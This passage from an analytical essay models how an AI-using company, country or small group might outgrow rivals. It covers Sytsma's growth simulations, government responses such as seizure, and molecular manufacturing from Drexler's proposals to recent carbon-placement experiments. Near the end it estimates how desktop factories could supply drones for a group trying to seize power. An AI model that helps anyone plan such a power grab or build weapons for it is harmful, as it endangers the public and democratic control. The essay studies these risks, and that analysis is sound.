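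When hardware is plentiful, two equations determine what happens next:

yearly change in x = λₓx + βz

yearly change in z = ρx + λ_z z

Here x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. A negative λ means that copying and competition would close a gap if nothing else happened. If λ is −0.14, for instance, half the gap would close in about five years. The parameter β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much improving the AI increases its use.

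If both λs are negative, the lead still grows when β × ρ is larger than λₓ × λ_z. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. The products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower copies quickly. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The products are 0.005 and 0.0625, so the lead fades.

The leader can increase its lead through this cycle of use and learning, or because better AI directly speeds up AI research, which makes λₓ positive. It can also spend its extra income on hardware that the follower can't afford, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn more.

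Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent, depending on how long the early advantage lasted and how fast capital could adjust. A longer early advantage made the eventual gap larger but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, better AI directly sped up AI research. In his shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he puts the median time to that gap at about 10 years with this feedback and 14.5 without it.

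These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, which made it positive in about five-eighths of the simulations. Someone who thought self-improving AI was unlikely would choose a different range and get far fewer extreme results. The finding that a lead can grow without self-improving AI is more solid because it follows from the equations, although such growth occurred in only 82 of the 2,024 extreme cases.

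The model also fits two rival countries much better than a company and the world. It leaves out third parties, alliances and military force, and its blocs start out roughly equal. Davidson's company would have to grow 400-fold relative to the rest of the world economy to match it in size, while Sytsma's leading blocs typically took a decade or more to gain a factor of 100.

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger policy combined limits on chips, supply chains and new infrastructure. At full strength, it prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. Restricting the leader's sales in other countries prevented the gap in 19 per cent of cases without self-improving AI and 1 per cent with it. He found that weaker measures taken early often worked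 better than strong ones taken late.

### What a state can buy, block or seize

A government facing a private company would rarely need to wait for a fivefold gap. It could outbid the company for the machine tools and construction crews both wanted. Thirteen per cent of American output is about $4 trillion a year, 40 times the $100 billion seed. The US government also has the legal power to put its own orders ahead of other customers' for national defence. Waiting behind those orders would slow the company's growth, however fast its factories could otherwise copy themselves.

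Governments can also block a company's products quickly. Binder notes that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release. That order applied to software, but officials could refuse a company building factories many more things, including permits, grid connections and imported chips.

Davidson expects the company to lobby hard, fight in court and try to make the government depend on its services. But he says its success depends partly on the government not intervening, and that officials would have very strong national security reasons to intervene, because the company could use its industry to make weapons. Foreign governments might resort to sabotage or military attacks, which *Against racing to AGI* argues states would consider if a rival's AI threatened to subjugate them. The company's factories and solar fields would be vulnerable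 because they are easy to find and can't move.

A government might prefer seizing the factories to destroying them. If it could also get control of the AI that ran them, it would take over the company's whole head start, which would be larger the longer the company had been growing. A group that already controlled the government would not face this threat, and it would start with a national economy instead of a seed. Davidson thinks a coup is one way a country might end up making a determined effort to outgrow the rest of the world.

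The time a government would have to respond depends mostly on the doubling time. Suppose American officials took no notice until a company owned 1 per cent as much industrial capital as the rest of the country. If the rest of the country's stock stayed the same, the company would need 6.6 more doublings to match it. That would take nearly eight years at 14 months per doubling, but less than seven months at one month per doubling, about as long as Mississippi took to approve xAI's permanent turbines.

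## Molecular manufacturing

A group that builds with steel and concrete needs mines, power lines and many suppliers, so other people will know about it long before it is powerful. Molecular manufacturing might remove most of these needs. If molecule-sized machines could build most products, including copies of themselves, from a few simple chemicals, a small group would need a laboratory instead of an industrial base, and its seed might weigh a kilogram. In 2026 a Canadian company showed it could place carbon atoms two at a time, which is still very far from such a seed.

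### Drexler's proposal

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler published the idea in *Molecular Engineering* (1981). He expected chemists to learn to design proteins and then to build machinery that could hold reactive molecules in exact positions. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas until they happen to meet. Drexler's machinery would press a molecule against one spot on a workpiece so that it bonded only there, a process he calls mechanosynthesis. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they build proteins by joining amino acids one at a time, in the order that a strand of RNA specifies.

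In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined an assembler, a box smaller than a living cell, with a robot arm about 100 atoms long. Freitas and Merkle quote his estimate of how fast it could copy itself. With several arms and a simple computer, the machine would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to be safe. If it placed a million atoms a second, roughly the speed of a fast enzyme, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy also copied itself, there would be 68 billion assemblers after ten hours.

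Small machines can work this fast because their parts travel shorter distances. Drexler, in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, argues that mechanical parts naturally move at about the same speed whatever their size. If an arm one metre long makes one stroke a second, an arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, makes a million strokes a second. If each arm can move a tenth of its own weight per stroke, the large one needs ten seconds to move its own weight in parts, and the small one needs a hundred-thousandth of a second.

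By 1992 Drexler had replaced the floating assembler with a desktop factory. It would weigh about a kilogram, take in a solution of small organic molecules and turn out a kilogram of product an hour. According to Freitas and Merkle, it has ten stages, each joining small blocks into larger ones for the next.

The small stages take up little room. In a simplified version that Freitas and Merkle describe, a module one metre wide takes 100 seconds to assemble a product from eight blocks. A module half as wide works twice as fast, so it makes two blocks in that time, and four such modules make all eight. Each has an eighth of the large module's volume, so the four together take up half as much space. The stage before that takes up a quarter as much, and so on, so all the smaller stages together fit into the same space as the last one. The factory is only about as productive for its weight as final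 assembly in an ordinary factory, because its largest arms limit its speed. Its advantage is that it also replaces the refinery, the chemical works and the parts suppliers.

At a kilogram an hour, the factory could copy itself in about an hour, but only if it can make all its own parts. We can't tell from the output rate whether it meets this closure requirement.

Another difficulty is heat, which makes every molecule jiggle. Drexler calculates that a stiff enough arm would wobble by about 0.014 nanometres at room temperature, a tenth of the error that a typical reaction could tolerate. Heat would then spoil as few as one operation in 10¹⁵.

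### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought such machines would never exist. He made two objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American. The first was that the machine's fingers would be too fat. A bond depends on all the atoms around it, so a machine placing one atom would also have to control its neighbours. That would take many fingers, and since they too are made of atoms, they would not fit into a space one nanometre wide. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky, because the atom they carried would often bond to them and not come off.

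*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters in which the two men argued about this. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes don't need them either. His machines would hold a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to one another.

Smalley replied that if Drexler meant something like an enzyme, it would need water and could make only things that survive in water. That would rule out silicon crystals, steel and most other materials of modern industry. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect that one had broken.

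Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms, rather than water, would bring the molecules together, and keeping them apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Computers and spare parts would deal with breakdowns, as they do in ordinary factories. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

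Smalley's point about water seems weaker, because industry already grows silicon and diamond from hot gases. His doubt about the list of reactions was harder to answer, because Drexler had calculations but almost no experiments.

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and Congress commissioned something close to one from the US National Academies. The result was the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee found no flaw in the physics, but said nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such factories. Building them would require tools that did not exist, and modelling a stable structure does not show how to make it. The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets, which engineers eventually built, and to present-day studies of space elevators. It recommended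 funding experiments that could test the theory.

### Two carbon atoms at a time

Researchers have now done some of those experiments. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and detects single atoms from the tiny current between the two. The team, at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, instead puts a flat silicon chip where the tip would normally be and builds on that chip. Tall molecules standing on a second piece of silicon image the chip and supply the atoms. The team includes Freitas and Merkle, who wrote the history of self-copying machines.

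Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used this method to add carbon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). Each tall molecule stands on three legs and holds up a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. A coating of hydrogen keeps the chip from reacting, so the team removed two hydrogen atoms where the carbon should go. They took off the iodine with a voltage, lined the molecule up with the gap and switched the voltage off. Then they pushed the two surfaces together, 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper on each try, and took a picture after each one. Once the carbon had bonded to the chip, pulling the surfaces apart broke its bond to the molecule. The team did all this in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (minus 269 degrees Celsius).

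The team placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. It also attached new pairs to pairs already on the chip, making two side-by-side chains of four atoms each. The four steps in making the chains worked 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time, so all four would succeed in a row about 70 per cent of the time.

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), tests Smalley's objections directly. The team used the same molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. A germanium atom connects the carbon to the rest of this molecule. The team made a new molecule with a carbon atom in place of the germanium, which gives a stronger bond. The new molecule never released its carbon pair. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them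 at the milder temperature of 77 kelvin.

Sticky fingers are therefore a real problem, but chemists can adjust how sticky they are. Smalley was also right that neighbouring atoms matter. Covering the atoms around the target with hydrogen raised the success rate from 54 to 93 per cent, without any extra fingers. His best objection is still that the list of reactions is short. The team can remove hydrogen or silicon and add carbon to silicon or to other carbon, but a general-purpose factory would need many more reactions.

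The table compares the X with the smallest assembler Drexler designed, using figures from Freitas and Merkle.

| | Cowie and colleagues' X | Drexler's smallest assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 18 | About 20 million |
| Moving parts | None | About 100 |
| Failed steps | 3 to 16 in 100, depending on the step | At most 1 in 100 million |

Building the assembler two atoms at a time would take 10 million steps, or 19 years at one step a minute. Even at the team's best success rate, the process would leave about 300,000 mistakes. Faster microscopes could greatly shorten the work. The mistakes are a harder problem, although Blue and colleagues have already removed some stray silicon atoms, a simple form of error correction.

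### DNA machines and designed proteins

Other laboratories work in water, with DNA and proteins, and can make far larger structures because the pieces assemble themselves. In 2017 a team at New York University made small rafts of folded DNA that copied a pattern. The number of copies roughly doubled with each cycle of heat and ultraviolet light, and passed seven million after 24 cycles. But the researchers supplied the rafts ready-made, so the system resembles von Neumann's machine in its sea of spare parts. In 2018 a team in Munich built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long that electric fields could swing to a chosen position within milliseconds. DNA is flexible, however, and mechanosynthesis requires an arm that stays still to within a fraction of an atom's width.

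Protein design has come further. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 2022 his group made a protein axle that fits inside a protein ring, though only random thermal motion turns it, and the group has since designed working enzymes. So chemists have largely taken the first step that Drexler proposed in 1981, but they have not used designed proteins to build a programmable machine that positions reactive molecules. They still make the proteins with living cells, or with ribosomes taken from cells, so a group that relied on this method would copy its products without copying the factory that makes them.

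### Building the first machine

The ideal tool for building an assembler would be another assembler, so somebody has to build the first one with other tools. One way is to keep improving the microscopes. A laboratory would need vacuum chambers, microscopes that work at very low temperatures, silicon chips with almost no defects, and chemists to make each new kind of tall molecule. This equipment is expensive, but a rich group could buy it. The group would then have to show that it could add other elements, build upwards as well as across a surface, reload a used molecule, and make a part that moves. Each of these steps could take many experiments.

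Drexler prefers to go in stages. Molecules that assemble themselves in water would form crude machines, which would build stiffer and more precise ones, until the machines no longer needed water. He admits that stiff, diamond-like parts are the easiest to simulate reliably but among the hardest to make, while flexible molecules such as proteins are easier to make but harder to predict. AI can now predict how proteins fold, which has reduced that last difficulty.

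The Ottawa experiments suggest how much more AI could do by calculation. The team expected the stronger carbon bond to make its molecule remove silicon, and the molecule did so in the experiment. But calculation couldn't settle what the original molecule would do, because the two bonds that might break differ in strength by only 0.03 electronvolts. Chemists usually consider a calculation accurate if it is within 0.04 electronvolts, so close cases like this require an experiment.

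Suppose the first assembler would take human researchers 20 years to build, with five spent thinking and 15 spent making molecules, cooling microscopes and waiting for results. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the work would still take 15 years. To save more time, AI would have to choose experiments better so that it needed fewer, or run many in parallel. A hundred microscopes can test a hundred molecules at once, but they can't speed up experiments that each depend on the result of the last.

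Nobody knows how long molecular manufacturing would take to develop. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* states that technology timetables "can't be calculated from the laws of nature". In a debate with Lee, Cotra imagined superintelligent AI in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory work until they produced small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She found it hard to justify a very low probability for this. Lee thought AI would probably find a method like this eventually, but that it could take decades.

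Davidson and Hadshar put nanotechnology last in their three stages of growth. They write in their Forethought note that developing some technologies may require experimental equipment that only an industrial explosion can provide, but that AI might develop nanotechnology without one. For a small group, this order matters more than the date nanotechnology arrives, because if molecular manufacturing needs a huge industrial base first, whoever already owns that base will get it first.

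### Flies, rats and factories

Davidson and Hadshar use organisms to estimate how fast physical growth could get. Some bacteria double in hours or less, but they are probably too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and in good conditions their numbers can double in days. Rats are stronger and cleverer, and their numbers can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks.

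Small living things copy themselves faster than large ones. Freitas and Merkle find that replication time rises roughly with the fourth root of body mass. A rat weighs about 300 trillion times as much as a bacterium, so it should take about 4,200 times as long to replicate. If the bacterium doubles in 20 minutes, the rat should take 58 days, which is not far from the actual six weeks.

But an industrial base has to make steel, glass, motors and chips, which no animal makes. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that small replicators might, on a signal, stop multiplying and start to build larger machines. That step is the difficult part, and we can't estimate how long it would take from the doubling time of flies.

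Animals also depend on food that other organisms have made. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, points out that even bacteria depend on a web of other life. He thinks lichen, which grows slowly, may be the simplest organism that can support itself, and he suspects that replicators have to trade speed for generality. A rat colony that had to grow its own grain would double much less often than every six weeks. The comparison is good evidence that physics allows complicated objects to copy themselves in days, but it gives little reason to think an industrial economy could.

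### Power, heat and usable force

Even a perfect desktop factory would need electricity. Drexler says that each kilogram of product would give off a small multiple of the heat that conventional chemical processing does. Suppose the factory used only as much energy as making Binder's one-year solar film takes by ordinary methods, about 41 megajoules a kilogram. A one-kilogram factory making a kilogram of product an hour would then draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as five or six electric kettles, and would have to shed most of that as heat.

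The factory would need about 285 square metres of that film, weighing 28 kilograms, to power itself. Each copy would therefore consist of one kilogram of factory and 28 of solar film, and would take 29 hours to make instead of one. After 18 doublings, or about three weeks, there would be 262,000 factories under 75 square kilometres of film. They would consume at least 262 tonnes of purified chemicals an hour, so the group would again need suppliers and a great deal of land. Thinner film would help, as would a grid connection for the first few doublings.

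A group that wanted weapons might not need to grow that much. One megawatt, about what a small data centre uses, would run 88 of these factories, which could make 10,000 one-kilogram drones in five days. 80,000 Hours suggested that a private army of that size might be enough to seize power. But the factories could make drones only if their tools could handle every element in a motor, a battery and a munition. The group would also have to design the drones, test them outdoors and learn to use them against armed opponents.

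The group might also have competitors. Drexler wrote in 2003 that for a country in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament. If governments came to agree with him, the group would be racing state laboratories that could afford far more microscopes.
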